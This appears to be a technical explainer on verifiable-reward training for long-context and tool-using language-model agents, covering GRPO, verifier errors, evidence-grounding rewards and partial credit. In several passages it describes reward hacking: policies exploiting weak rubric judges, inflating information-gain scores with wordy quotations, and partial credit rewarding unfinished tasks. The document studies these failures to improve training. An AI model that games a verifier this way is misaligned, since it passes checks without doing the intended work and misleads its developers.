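# Verifiable rewards for long-context and tool-using language-model agents: what verifiers can and cannot certify

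## How verifiable rewards train an agent, and what it means to certify a result

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models by trial and error, using an automatic check instead of human ratings. The model attempts a task, the check accepts or rejects the result, and training makes attempts like the accepted ones more likely. Developers first used RLVR for mathematics and code, where a program can compare an answer with a key or run tests. They now also use it for agents, which are language models that work through long documents, call tools such as search engines and databases, and change things outside the conversation.

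The *policy* is the model being trained, which assigns a probability to each possible next action. A *rollout* is one complete attempt at a task, including the reasoning, tool calls, tool outputs and final answer. The *verifier* is the program or model that checks a rollout or its results and returns a verdict. The *reward* is the number computed from that verdict and used in training.

Before RLVR, the reward usually came from a second neural network that had learned to predict which answers people prefer. *Tulu 3* (2024), an open recipe for the later stages of language-model training, replaced that network with a simple function and gave the method its name. The function returned 10 for a verifiably correct answer and 0 for anything else, over roughly 30,000 prompts in mathematics and instruction following. The gains were modest. On a set of school mathematics problems, the smaller model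 rose from 84.3% to 87.6% and the larger one stayed at 93.5%. Two months later, *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) reported that a model trained with rule-based rewards alone rose from 15.6% to 77.9% on a mathematics competition. DeepSeek-AI kept learned reward models out of its reasoning tasks because it had found them open to *reward hacking*, in which a policy earns reward by satisfying the check without doing the intended work. A fixed program seemed safer, but how much safer depends on what passing its check establishes.

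### One update, worked through

Suppose a company has paid a €40,000 invoice late. It gives its agent the 200-page contract file and instructs it to find the late-payment penalty and pay it to the supplier. Clause 14.3, on page 62, sets the penalty at 2% of the invoice, but an amendment on page 171 lowers it to 1.5%, so the company owes €600 rather than €800. The agent can search the file, open pages, and send money through a payment tool.

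The policy produces a group of rollouts for this task, say four (DeepSeek-AI sampled 16 per question). In the first, the agent finds the amendment and pays the supplier €600. In the second, it stops at clause 14.3 and pays €800. In the third, it reaches the right figure but pays a different supplier with a similar name. In the fourth, it runs out of turns before reporting or paying anything. A verifier that accepts only the complete result returns the rewards 1, 0, 0, 0.

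The most common way to turn such rewards into an update is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced as a cheaper alternative to an older algorithm, PPO. PPO trains a second model to estimate how well an attempt is likely to go. GRPO drops that model and compares each rollout with its siblings. For a group of G rollouts with rewards r₁ to r_G, the *advantage* of rollout i is

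$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where μ is the mean of the group's rewards and σ is their standard deviation. In the contract task μ is 0.25 and σ is about 0.433. The accepted rollout gets (1 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about 1.73, and each rejected one gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about −0.58. The update then makes every token (word or word fragment) that the policy wrote in the accepted rollout more likely, and every token it wrote in the other three less likely, with a third of the weight. Further terms in the objective limit how far the policy can move at once.

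Dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale of the rewards, so a reward of 10 has the same effect as a reward of 1, and a lone rollout with half credit among three zeros also gets an advantage of 1.73. Rarer successes get much larger advantages, such as about 3.87 for one success among 16 attempts.

If the verifier rejects all four rollouts or accepts all four, every reward equals the mean, so every numerator is zero and the policy learns nothing from the group. *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats the rejection of all rollouts as a critical failure of RLVR because it occurs on the hardest tasks. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that equal-reward groups are common even when the verifier is correct, and that some systems filter them out.

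The formula does not refer to the contract. If the verifier had mistakenly accepted the rollout with the €800 payment and rejected the other three, that rollout would have received the advantage of 1.73. As Gupta and Joshi observe, GRPO amplifies whatever the verifier accepts.

### Long files, tool calls and one late reward

In a mathematics problem, the policy writes one continuous text and the verifier checks the end of it. An agent's rollout alternates between the policy and the outside world. Wolfe's *Agentic RL* describes a loop in which the policy writes a tool call, software executes it, the result joins the text that the policy reads, and the policy writes again. Training typically excludes the tool's output from the update because the policy did not write it. The relevant state also includes things outside the text, such as files, databases and accounts, which the agent can alter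 and may see only in part.

Such rollouts run for 10 to more than 100 turns and routinely reach 100,000 to 500,000 tokens or more, according to Zhang's *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026). When the only reward arrives at the end, GRPO gives every step of the rollout the same advantage, a limitation that *VeriGate* (2026) aims to fix. If one wrong tool call on turn 3 makes the rollout fail, dozens of correct actions after it receive the same penalty. In the contract task, the agent that paid the wrong supplier had searched well and found the amendment on page 171, but the update makes that search less likely along with the transfer. *Credit assignment* is the problem of working out which decisions deserve the reward.

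When a document is long, the agent also has to find the passages that should support the answer, a skill known as *grounding*. It can't work out what page 171 of this contract contains from general knowledge about contracts. Chen, Shieh and Bing (2026) argue in *LongRLVR* that a reward for the final answer alone is too sparse to teach grounding.

An *outcome reward* is given once, at the end, for the final result. A *dense reward* also scores parts of the work, such as the evidence selected, single steps or individual test assertions. *DeepSeekMath* described a version of GRPO with a score for each reasoning step, in which a token's advantage is the sum of the normalized scores for its own step and all later ones, so an early mistake doesn't lower the advantage of a later step that scored well. Wolfe reports that GLM-5.2's developers instead went back from GRPO to PPO for long tasks, so that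 a trained critic could estimate an advantage for each token. Both approaches change how the reward is spread over a rollout, but the reward still comes from a verifier.

### What acceptance certifies

Acceptance by a verifier *certifies* a property P if every rollout that would pass the check has P. The check depends only on o(y), which is what the verifier reads of rollout y.

The definition requires the designer to name the property being certified, which is often narrower than expected. Lean is a programming language for mathematical proofs, with a small core program, the kernel, that checks every proof. It is about as strict as verifiers get. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, point out that the kernel certifies only that a proof establishes a given formal statement, not that the statement matches the problem someone meant to pose. A plain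 string comparison can be just as exact when it certifies that the answer field contains "600". Narrow properties like these are easy to certify exactly. For the broad properties that designers care about, such as "the agent found the penalty and paid it", most verifiers have an error rate, so a pass does not guarantee that the property holds.

The words "given what the verifier can read" also matter, because the verifier must treat a good and a bad result alike if both produce the same o(y). *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) shows this for a task in which a model either proves that a goal follows from its premises or declares that it does not. A checker cannot distinguish a failed proof of a provable goal from a bluffed proof of an unprovable one, so any reward based on the checker alone must be the same for both. Rewarding them differently requires knowing beforehand whether the goal is provable.

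Measured against the designer's intended standard, a verifier can go wrong in two directions. A *false positive* is a wrong result that it accepts, and a *false negative* is a right result that it rejects. Gupta and Joshi cite measurements by Cai and colleagues on the mathematics set MATH-500: a rule-based checker produced 10.4% false negatives and no false positives, while a language model in the same role produced 33.6% false positives and 16.2% false negatives. The counts depend on the standard. If the designer wants valid reasoning as well as a right answer, a correct figure reached through a blunder becomes a false positive. Only false positives break certification. A verifier that rejected everything would never vouch for a bad result, but it would also give every group equal rewards and so train nothing. (How much either kind of error harms learning depends largely on whether the policy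 can learn to trigger it.)

An accepted result can be bad for three reasons. One is *verifier error*, where the check gives the wrong verdict on the property it should test. In versions of Lean before 4.20.0, a command named "apply?" could report success even though no theorem had passed the kernel in the ordinary way, and at least three proofs claimed for the theorem-proving model DeepSeek-Prover-V2 depended on this bug. Language models used as verifiers make such errors far more often. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained policies on medical and science questions, using a language model to check responses against a list of criteria, and then had three stronger models judge the same responses. The share of newly credited medical criteria that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training with a weak verifier,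 but stayed between 15% and 21% with a strong one. The most common error was crediting a criterion that required two things when the response contained only one. The three judges can also be wrong, though requiring them to agree keeps the estimate conservative.

*Specification error* occurs when a check correctly tests a property that is not what the designer wanted, so even a perfect checker would not prevent it. Ammanamanchi and colleagues found a benchmark problem that asks for a proof of an inequality and for the cases in which equality holds. Its Lean version contains only the inequality, so a flawless proof solves half the problem. Mahmoud and colleagues found the same kind of error after switching to the stronger verifier. Judges who followed the list of criteria preferred the trained policy, while judges without the list preferred the model from before training. The responses had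 become more complete, which the criteria rewarded, but less accurate and less concise.

The remaining reason is that the verifier never sees some of the evidence. Suppose the payment tool returns "accepted", the agent reports success, and an hour later the bank returns the money because the account is closed. A verifier that reads only the transcript can reason correctly about it and still be wrong. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore distinguishes between record evidence, which consists of the agent's logged tool calls, and world evidence, which comes from inspecting the files or state that the agent left behind. If only record evidence supports a requirement about the world, its system counts the result as unverified. On 36 command-line tasks that each had both passing and failing attempts, the system ranked a passing attempt at the top in 30, ties included,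 compared with 24 for the same language model scoring transcripts. The two methods also differ in other ways, so access to the files may explain only part of the gap.

The boundaries between these cases depend on how the designer words the property. Suppose whoever wrote the answer key for the contract task missed the amendment and entered €800. If the check should establish that the answer matches the key, it works and the specification is at fault. If it should establish that the answer is the penalty due, the verifier is wrong. The distinction matters in practice because each case needs a different repair. A better judge does not fix a badly chosen criterion, and neither a better judge nor a better criterion will reveal a bank transfer that the verifier cannot look up.

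*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves that a developer cannot find the bad acceptances from the training logs alone, even if the logs hold every prompt, response, verdict and gradient. Suppose every accepted response is right in one world and some are wrong in another, but the verifier returns the same verdicts in both. Training then unfolds in the same way and leaves the same kind of record, so no monitor that works from the record alone can tell the two worlds apart. With the mistaken €800 key, for example, the reward curve would still rise as expected. The proof does not apply to someone with outside knowledge of what is correct, such as a person who checks page 171 of the contract.

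### Four checks on the contract task

A designer could check the invented contract task in at least four ways.

| Check | What it reads | What acceptance certifies | A bad result it would accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount | The agent's final answer | The answer states €600 | The agent guessed the figure, or never sent the money |
| Clause cited | The references in the answer | The answer names the amendment | The agent names the amendment but took its figure from elsewhere |
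| Payment recorded | The company's payment ledger after the run | The ledger holds a €600 transfer to the right supplier | The agent paid twice |
| Nothing else changed | Copies of the company's database, ledger included, from before and after | No record differs except the one payment | The agent emailed the contract to a stranger |

Some checks catch errors that others miss. A double payment passes the payment check but fails the last check, which tests a frame condition, the programmer's term for a statement of what a task must leave unchanged. A set of verifiers that jointly determine the reward is called a *verifier bank*. If all four checks accept, they certify the four properties in the third column, but not that the agent did the job. If the supplier had waived the penalty in a letter that is not in the file, every check would accept a payment that nobody owed.

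The same checks can supply a dense reward. If each is worth a quarter of a point, the rollout that did everything right earns 1. The one that paid €800 earns 0, because it cited only clause 14.3 and made a transfer nobody asked for. The one that paid the wrong supplier earns 0.5 for the right amount and the right clause. The one that ran out of turns earns 0.25, because it made no unwanted changes. Their advantages are about 1.52, −1.18, 0.17 and −0.51, in that order. GRPO still applies one advantage to the whole rollout, so the third rollout's small positive advantage now reinforces both the search that found the amendment, as the designer hoped, and the payment to the wrong supplier. To reward the search without the payment, training has to attach the reward to the evidence the agent selected or to the step it took.

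## Rewarding the choice of evidence in long documents

One way to reward a good search is to make the policy name the passages it relies on, and then compare them with a key. LongRLVR (Chen et al., March 2026) does this by cutting each document into numbered chunks. The policy writes the numbers of the chunks it selected, then its answer, and the reward depends on both. The paper makes the strongest case so far for dense rewards in long contexts, because it explains mathematically why training stalls when only the answer is rewarded, and also reports controlled experiments on three models.

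### Why the answer alone teaches so little about evidence

The mathematical account splits the policy in two. Given a document X and a question Q, the policy selects a set of chunks Z and then writes an answer y:

$$\pi(y, Z \mid X, Q) = \pi_{\text{gnd}}(Z \mid X, Q)\;\pi_{\text{ans}}(y \mid X, Q, Z)$$

Chen and colleagues call these factors the grounding head and the answer head, although a single language model produces both outputs, one after the other.

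Let zⱼ be 1 if the policy selects chunk j and 0 if it doesn't, and let pⱼ be the probability that it does. Training changes pⱼ by adjusting an underlying score sⱼ, called a logit. The gradient measures how strongly the reward pushes that score up. The derivative of the log-probability of a selection with respect to sⱼ is zⱼ − pⱼ, so for any reward r

$$\frac{\partial\,\mathbb{E}[r]}{\partial s_j}=\mathbb{E}[r\,(z_j-p_j)]=p_j(1-p_j)\Big(\mathbb{E}[r\mid z_j=1]-\mathbb{E}[r\mid z_j=0]\Big)$$

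The difference in the large brackets is how much more a rollout earns, on average, when it includes chunk j.

Suppose a question requires four chunks, the policy selects each one independently with probability 0.1, and the reward is 1 if it selects all four and 0 otherwise. A rollout with chunk j has a 0.1³ = 0.001 chance of reward, because it also needs the other three, and a rollout without chunk j has none. The gradient for chunk j is therefore 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.001 = 0.00009. Each additional required chunk makes this gradient ten times smaller, an effect called the *vanishing grounding gradient*.

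If the policy also receives a context reward of 0.25 for each required chunk it selects, selecting chunk j earns 0.25 regardless of what else the rollout contains. This adds 0.09 × 0.25 = 0.0225 to the gradient, 250 times as much as the answer reward adds.

The difference is equally large in GRPO's groups. With the answer reward alone, one rollout in 10,000 succeeds, so only about one in 1,250 groups of eight contains a success. The other groups have equal rewards and so provide no learning signal. With the context reward, about 97% of groups contain unequal rewards.

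This result depends on how the answer reward responds to partial evidence, and the problem is confined to questions whose evidence has to be combined. The published theorem, which is more general than the example, allows the expected answer reward to rise as the policy selects more of the required chunks. It bounds the gradient for chunk j using the probability that the selection already contains whatever makes chunk j useful. If every chunk is useful on its own, that probability is 1 and the gradient does not vanish. For instance, if the question asks for four separate facts and the answer earns a quarter of a point for each, the answer-only gradient is 0.0225, the same as from the context reward.

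The bound can also fail when the policy tends to select the required chunks together, although Chen and colleagues state the theorem for policies with such dependencies. Suppose the policy selects all four chunks with probability 0.1 and otherwise selects none. Every rollout that includes chunk j then includes the other three, so the answer-only gradient is 0.09. This is ten times the theorem's bound and equals the gradient from the context reward. A policy that writes chunk numbers in sequence can base each choice on the earlier ones, so real selections probably fall between this extreme and full independence.

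The proof therefore identifies conditions under which answer-only training stalls, but whether they hold has to be tested empirically. These conditions seem to have held in the training runs that Chen and colleagues report. With the answer reward alone, the share of required chunks that the policy found soon stopped rising, and its accuracy levelled off too.

### A score for evidence, gated by the answer

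A reward that only added points for required chunks would teach the policy to select the whole document. Chen and colleagues instead use the F-beta score, which combines precision P (the share of selected chunks that are required) with recall R (the share of required chunks that the policy selected):

$$F_\beta=(1+\beta^2)\,\frac{P\,R}{\beta^2P+R}$$

The F-score uses β = 2 to give recall more weight, because missing an essential passage usually does more harm than including a useless one. If the policy selects six chunks, including three of the four required, precision is 0.5, recall is 0.75, and the F-score is 5 × 0.375 / 2.75, or about 0.68.

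The context reward then depends partly on whether the answer is right:

$$r_{\text{ctx}}=\eta F_\beta+(1-\eta)\,r_{\text{ans}}F_\beta$$

With η at 0.1, the context reward is the full F-score if the answer is right and a tenth of it if the answer is wrong. The total reward is the answer reward plus the context reward. The totals below assume a document of 64 chunks, four of which the question requires, and an answer reward of 1 or 0.

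| Chunks selected | F | Total if the answer is right | Total if the answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly the four required | 1.00 | 2.00 | 0.10 |
| Six, including three required | 0.68 | 1.68 | 0.07 |
| All 64 | 0.25 | 1.25 | 0.03 |
| None of the required | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

A right answer with a useless selection gets ten times the reward of a wrong answer with a perfect selection, so the policy has little incentive to improve its selection for its own sake. The small η still matters on hard questions. When all eight answers in a group are wrong, every reward is 0.1 × F, and GRPO's division by the standard deviation cancels the 0.1. Differences in evidence then affect the update as much as they would with a larger η, whereas with η at 0 the group would provide no training signal.

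The theorem covers only a plain sum of weights, so the support for the gated F-score is experimental. Chen and colleagues tried several values of η and got the best results at 0.1. They also trained a model on the evidence score alone. That model's benchmark results rose quickly at first and later declined, while its answer accuracy in training stayed flat.

### The experiments

Training on this reward requires questions that come with a list of the chunks needed to answer them. Such data is rare, so Chen and colleagues generated it with a language model. They collected books, scientific papers and code of 8,000 to 64,000 tokens, split each document into 64 chunks, and grouped chunks on similar subjects. For each of four groups per document, the open-weight model Qwen3-235B-A22B wrote three candidate questions, each with an answer and the chunks it marked as necessary. The same model rated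 the candidates from 1 to 10. The researchers kept the best candidate for each document if it scored at least 9, which left 46,000 questions.

The LongRLVR experiments used Llama 3.1 8B and two Qwen2.5 models, with 7 and 14 billion parameters. Each model had three versions. Two were trained separately on the same data, one with answer-only RLVR and the other with LongRLVR. The third was trained to imitate the reference answers.

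RULER-QA is a synthetic test whose questions require several facts from a text of up to 128,000 tokens. The 14B model scored 73.17 on it after answer-only training and 88.90 after LongRLVR. The corresponding scores were 66.90 and 78.67 for the 7B model, and 67.80 and 80.33 for the Llama model. LongBench v2 is harder and has 503 multiple-choice questions about realistic documents. The 14B model scored 39.8 on it after answer-only training and 46.5 after LongRLVR.

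Before any of this training, the 14B model scored 75.20 on RULER-QA and 40.2 on LongBench v2, so answer-only training made it slightly worse on both. That fits the theory, but it also makes the answer-only baseline easy to beat, and other teams have since had much better results with answer-only rewards.

### What agreement with the labels certifies

Comparing two lists of chunk numbers is deterministic, but the reference list is a language model's estimate of what the question requires. A high F-score therefore certifies agreement with the chunks that Qwen3-235B-A22B listed. That model also rated its own work, so the filter is unlikely to catch mistakes the model makes consistently.

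A training example from Chen and colleagues shows that the key can be debatable. The document is the novel *The Last American*, and the question is why a people called the Mehrikans die out despite winning a naval war. The key lists chunks 3, 29, 59 and 61. In their explanation, the researchers cite chunk 29 for climate and disease, chunk 59 for the cause of the war and chunk 61 for its outcome. They don't mention chunk 3, which describes the same climatic changes as chunk 29. A policy that selected only chunks 29, 59 and 61 would apparently have all the evidence it needed, but its F-score would be 0.79.

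A policy can score worse when it selects valid evidence that the key omits. Suppose a schedule at the back of the supplier's contract restates the 1.5% penalty rate, but the key lists only the amendment on page 171. A policy that relied on the schedule would earn no reward for finding it and would lose precision. By the designer's standard, such omissions produce false negatives. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a model may answer correctly from other supporting passages, but their theorem assumes that the reward from such answers does not depend on what the policy selects.

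Agreement with the key also doesn't show that the policy used the chunks it named, because the answer head receives the whole document along with the selection.

Imperfect labels may still be good enough to train on. When Chen and colleagues trained the 7B model on the best-rated candidates, it scored 38.6 on LongBench v2. It scored 36.6 with the median candidates and 34.8 with the worst. Answer-only training reached only 32.4, even with the best-rated candidates. The ratings cover the question, the answer and the evidence together, so this experiment doesn't isolate the effect of wrong evidence labels.

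### A separate test, and a score without labels

Gao and Marttinen (2026) tested the approach separately in *MAVEN*. They trained three models on 9,000 questions, a third of them from the LongRLVR data, first with an answer reward and then with an added F1 score for agreement with the evidence labels, which weighs precision and recall equally. Adding the F1 score helped every model slightly on every benchmark. On LongBench v2 the gains were 1.0 to 1.3 points, or five to seven questions. Llama 3.1 8B, which both groups trained, gained 1.0 point, compared with 3.8 in the original work. Gao and Marttinen used a different score and a training set a fifth of the size, so this isn't an exact replication, but the smaller gain suggests that the large gains depend on more than having evidence labels.

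In the same experiment, the policy learned to find more of the necessary passages, but it still kept distractors, which are passages that look relevant but mislead. Gao and Marttinen therefore let the policy edit its evidence as it goes. It can add a passage to a memory, link two passages, or drop one, and each action receives its own reward.

The rewards come from a frozen model, meaning one whose weights don't change during training. Let ℓ(E) be the average negative log-probability per token that the frozen model assigns to the correct answer when it sees the question and the evidence E. A lower ℓ means that the model finds the correct answer more predictable. Leaving out a small constant that prevents division by zero, the value of the evidence is

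$$V(E)=\frac{\ell(\varnothing)-\ell(E)}{\ell(\varnothing)}$$

where ∅ stands for no evidence. Adding or dropping a passage earns the resulting change in V, within limits, and the update applies that reward only to the tokens that make up the action.

This design has a version of the same problem as the answer reward. In the contract task, a frozen model that has seen only clause 14.3 would probably predict a penalty of €800. Adding that clause could then lower the value of the evidence, although the policy needs the clause to interpret the amendment. Gao and Marttinen compensate for this by adding a reward at the end of the rollout for each passage still in memory, equal to the amount by which V would fall without that passage.

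Their score requires the correct answer but no evidence labels. It is a model's estimate of how well the evidence predicts that answer, so a passage that mentioned €600 for some other reason might raise it too.

### Information gain in LongR

Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *LongR*, also do without evidence labels. They object that LongRLVR's fixed chunks can split information that belongs together and that chunk numbers interrupt the model's reasoning. (Chen and colleagues report that their trained models did about equally well with anything from 16 to 128 chunks per document, which answers part of the objection.) In LongR, the policy copies passages into its reasoning between square brackets. A frozen model then measures how much more predictable each quotation s becomes once it has the question and the document:

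$$r(s)=1-\frac{\ell(s\mid \text{question, document})}{\ell(s)}$$

Here ℓ is the average negative log-probability per token of the quotation itself, and the context reward is the mean of r(s) over all quotations. In one example, a sentence containing a random identifier scores 0.91, because nobody could predict the identifier without the document. A common-sense sentence from the same document scores 0.38.

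That 0.38 is a problem because the sentence is irrelevant to the question. Almost any text copied from a document is easier to predict when the document is available. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that irrelevant quotations earn positive rewards, but argue that the ranking is what matters. They compared relevant sentences with irrelevant ones containing rare names, numerical records or other specific facts. The relevant sentence scored higher in every case, by 0.25 to 0.40 on average. Their policy also quoted about as few distractors as one without the context reward, though they tested this only in a simple task with a single fact to find.

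Taking the mean also lets a policy that quotes one excellent passage earn as much as one that quotes all four it needs, and quoting a necessary passage with a below-average score lowers the reward. The score therefore doesn't measure recall, and only the answer reward can discourage the policy from stopping early.

Small changes to such a score can let the policy exploit it. When Yu and colleagues left out the division by ℓ(s), the policy tended to produce wordy or obscure quotations, which have more uncertainty to remove. The 8B policy then did no better on LongBench v2 than one trained with an answer reward alone.

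The size of the frozen model made only a modest difference. With frozen models of 1.7, 4 and 32 billion parameters, the 8B policy scored 34.59, 36.23 and 36.83 on LongBench v2, and a 4B policy scored 35.09, 35.44 and 36.08. Scores from repeated evaluations of a single trained 8B policy ranged from 35.79 to 37.77, so the gain from 4 to 32 billion may be noise. Gao and Marttinen also saw almost no change when they swapped one frozen model for another. A rough estimate of usefulness seems to be enough for training, at least at this scale.

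The table compares how much each evidence score added to an answer reward on LongBench v2.

| Evidence score | Kind of score | Policies | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| F-beta against labels, gated (Chen and colleagues) | Deterministic check against a model-written key | 8B, 7B, 14B | 3.8, 6.2, 6.7 |
| F1 against labels (Gao and Marttinen) | Deterministic check against a key that is partly model-written | 8B, 14B, 30B | 1.0, 1.3, 1.1 |
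| Value of an edited memory (Gao and Marttinen) | Frozen model's estimate | 8B, 14B, 30B | 4.6, 4.7, 5.3 |
| Information gain of quotations (Yu and colleagues) | Frozen model's estimate | 8B | 4.4 |

Only the two rows from Gao and Marttinen use the same models and data. In those rows, the estimate did better than the deterministic check, but it also rewarded each action separately. Computing the same estimate only from the final set of evidence shrank the advantage substantially. Part of the gain therefore comes from where in the rollout the reward is given.

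### Gains without any score for evidence

A deterministic check also needs no model-written answer key if the document itself supplies one. In *Document Reconstruction Unlocks Scalable Long-Context RLVR*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) removed two to eight paragraphs from each document, shuffled them, and trained the policy to put them back in order. A list that uses every removed paragraph exactly once earns the share of paragraphs in the right place, so a perfect order earns 1. Any other list earns 0. With four paragraphs, swapping two and placing the others correctly earns 0.5.

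Partial credit keeps the reward from vanishing here too. A random order of eight paragraphs is perfect only once in 40,320 attempts, but on average it puts one paragraph in the right place and earns about 0.125. When Xiao and colleagues rewarded only perfect orders, their Qwen model did much worse, although their Llama model did about as well as before.

After training on 14,000 documents, the Qwen model's average on a set of RULER tasks rose from 68.86 to 72.20, and the Llama model's from 58.76 to 67.12. The gains carried over less well to questions about realistic documents. The two models scored 33.8 and 30.4 on LongBench v2, compared with 38.6 and 36.2 for the same models trained with LongRLVR. On one of RULER's question-answering tasks, the Qwen model fell from 70.6 to 65.0 at the greatest length. The check certifies that the policy restored the order of the text, which is a different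 skill from finding the passages that answer a question.

Other teams have kept to answer rewards and changed the questions. Lv, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *GoLongRL*, assembled 23,000 questions of nine types and gave each type a deterministic metric that suits it. The policy earns an exact-match score for a single fact, an F1 score for an exhaustive list, and a ranking score for items in order. Nothing in the reward refers to the choice of evidence. (Language models wrote and checked about 9,000 of the question-answer pairs, so part of this key is a model's estimate too.)

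With ordinary GRPO, this data raised a 4B model's average over six benchmarks from 53.0 to 62.2, and a 30B model's from 60.1 to 69.8. More than half of each gain came from MRCR, a benchmark that tests retrieval from long contexts. Lv and colleagues had noticed weak results on MRCR during development and added training questions that target that skill. But the models also gained 5.3 and 6.4 points on LongBench v2, about as much as LongRLVR added to its baselines.

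Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reward Engineering*, argue more directly against special rewards. They trained three models on 14,000 varied questions and scored answers by the share of the reference answer's words they contained, except in two of the eight datasets, where a language model judged them. The three models' averages over seven benchmarks rose by 7.2, 3.2 and 6.4 points. In a shorter run, adding a language model's score for the quality of the reasoning lowered the average from 57.58 to 56.29. That result doesn't count against LongRLVR, because the data had no evidence labels and the language model had to judge the reasoning without them.

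These successes are compatible with the vanishing gradient because two design choices weaken the conditions that the theorem needs. Xu and colleagues discarded every question that a 30B model got right in all four of its attempts or wrong in all four. A policy could sometimes answer the remaining questions, so the answer reward had correct answers to reinforce. Scoring by shared words also gives credit for partial answers, as do several of the metrics in GoLongRL.

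Discarding the hardest questions can hurt performance, however. When Chen and colleagues filtered out hard questions instead of easy ones, their 7B model's LongBench v2 score fell from 38.6 to 35.8. Answer-only recipes tend to discard questions that need several passages at once and that the policy almost never answers correctly, so evidence labels are probably most useful for those questions. Neither Xu and colleagues nor Lv and colleagues tried an evidence-label reward on their data, so it is unclear how much one would add to a well-chosen set of questions.

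Better reading also seems to help agents that use tools. Xu and colleagues further trained a web-research agent on their long documents, and its score rose from 66.1 to 70.9 on GAIA and from 27 to 34 on BrowseComp, two benchmarks that involve searching the web. Such an agent chooses its searches as it works, so nobody can number the chunks of evidence beforehand and write a key for them.

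## Rewarding intermediate steps in tool use

Most agents that search and act as they go still receive a single reward at the end of a task. In *T1*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a model to work at a computer's command line, sometimes for 300 or more tool calls per task. One batch of rollouts takes hundreds of hours of machine time, and a pass-or-fail check returns one bit for each rollout. The survey *The Horizon Gap* (2026) describes how a single final reward generally becomes sparser and noisier per step as tasks get longer.

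A reward that records only success or failure gives little information about any one decision. If one good search raises an agent's chance of success from 47.5% to 52.5%, a developer would need about 800 rollouts with the search and 800 without it to detect the difference at twice its standard error. GRPO often compares 8 or 16 rollouts of a task. The agent can still learn from such a weak signal because the errors average out over many updates, but it learns slowly.

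Developers try to fill the gap with two quantities. A *score* rates a step against a standard, such as whether a tool call was valid or matched a reference. *Credit* is the difference the step made to the final result, compared with what the agent might have done instead. In the contract task, opening page 62 deserves a good score because clause 14.3 is there, but it deserves no credit if the agent would have found the amendment and paid the right amount anyway.

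### Counting satisfied assertions

The simplest way to get more signal is to make the final verdict finer. In T1, each task comes with tests whose individual assertions report separately. Yang and colleagues set the reward to

$$r=\frac{P}{20}$$

where P is the number of assertions that pass. They use the number rather than the share because their harder tasks have more assertions. Passing 10 of 20 earns 0.5, while passing 2 of 4 earns 0.1. This assumes that assertions represent roughly equal amounts of work, which Yang and colleagues describe as a design principle and not a guarantee. It also means that an agent earns less for finishing a task with four assertions, the median number, than for half-finishing one with 20.

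Although the paper calls this a process reward, the whole sum arrives at the end of the rollout. T1 trains with PPO, whose critic then spreads it over the steps. With the settings in T1, the advantage of a token is

$$A_t=r-V(s_t)$$

where V(sₜ) is the final reward that the critic predicts just before the token. If the critic expects seven passing assertions and the rollout ends with nine, the token gets an advantage of 0.1. This takes account of what the agent had already achieved, but a mistake on turn 80 still lowers the advantage of every earlier token.

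The model scored 49.4% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks, before reinforcement learning and 64.0% after it. An earlier run with a pass-or-fail reward started from a weaker model and reached only 47.2%. The two runs also used different training tasks and different methods to stabilize training, so comparing them doesn't show how much of the gain came from counting assertions. Yang and colleagues note that a matched comparison is missing.

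The count alone may not be enough. With the same reward and GRPO, which has no critic, the model solved 46 of the 89 tasks after both 10 and 20 steps. The version with a critic solved 50 after 10 steps. The gap is small, since repeated evaluations of one model can differ by about three tasks, but the reward also did not trend upward during GRPO training.

Giving partial credit for each test passed encourages the agent to keep working to pass one more. In experiments with a smaller model, the number of turns grew uncontrollably. In the main run it doubled during training and then levelled off, but the final model took 94 turns per benchmark task, compared with 32 before reinforcement learning. Most of the improvement came on tasks of medium difficulty, where the success rate rose from 58% to 78%. On the hardest tasks, which partial credit was introduced to help with, it rose from 30% to 33%.

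### When partial credit changes the best policy

Partial credit can also reward an agent for leaving a task unfinished. Suppose the four checks on the contract task are worth a quarter of a point each. The agent has found the right figure and the right clause, but it isn't sure which of two similarly named suppliers to pay. If it reports the figure and pays nobody, it scores 0.75, because only the payment check fails. If it pays, it scores 1 for the right supplier and 0.5 for the wrong one. If it picks the right supplier with probability q, paying scores 0.5 + 0.5q on average, so paying nobody is better when q is below 0.5.

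With an all-or-nothing reward, stopping earns 0 and paying earns q, so the agent should always pay. A careful designer might well prefer the agent that stops, because a wrong payment costs real money, but here that preference is an unintended result of giving each check a quarter of a point.

Some added rewards can't have this effect. In 1999, Ng, Harada and Russell proved that a method called *potential-based reward shaping* leaves the best policy unchanged. The designer assigns each state s a potential Φ(s), a number for how promising the state looks. Moving from state s to state s′ then earns the extra reward

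$$F(s,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

where γ is the factor by which training discounts later rewards. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) adds the condition that matters for tasks that end: every final state must have a potential of zero. The potential doesn't have to be accurate.

*HarnessMDP* (2026) gives a version of the theorem for rollouts of fixed length without discounting. When the extra rewards are added up over H steps, all the potentials in between cancel:

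$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\big[\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big]=\Phi(s_H)-\Phi(s_0)=-\Phi(s_0)$$

Every rollout from the same starting state therefore gains or loses the same amount, and the ranking of policies stays the same. In the contract task, let the potential be the share of checks that currently pass. It starts at 0.25 because the check for unwanted changes already passes. An agent that finds the figure and the clause gains 0.5, then loses 0.75 when the rollout ends. An agent that also makes the payment gains 0.75, then loses 1. Both totals are −0.25, so only the original reward separates the two agents.

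In GRPO, adding potential-based rewards to a rollout's total does not change any advantage. All rollouts in a group start from the same state, so the constant disappears when GRPO subtracts the group's mean. These rewards can help only if training credits each step with the rewards that come after it. For a step at time t, those rewards add up to r − Φ(sₜ), which has the same form as the advantage in T1, with the potential in place of the critic's prediction.

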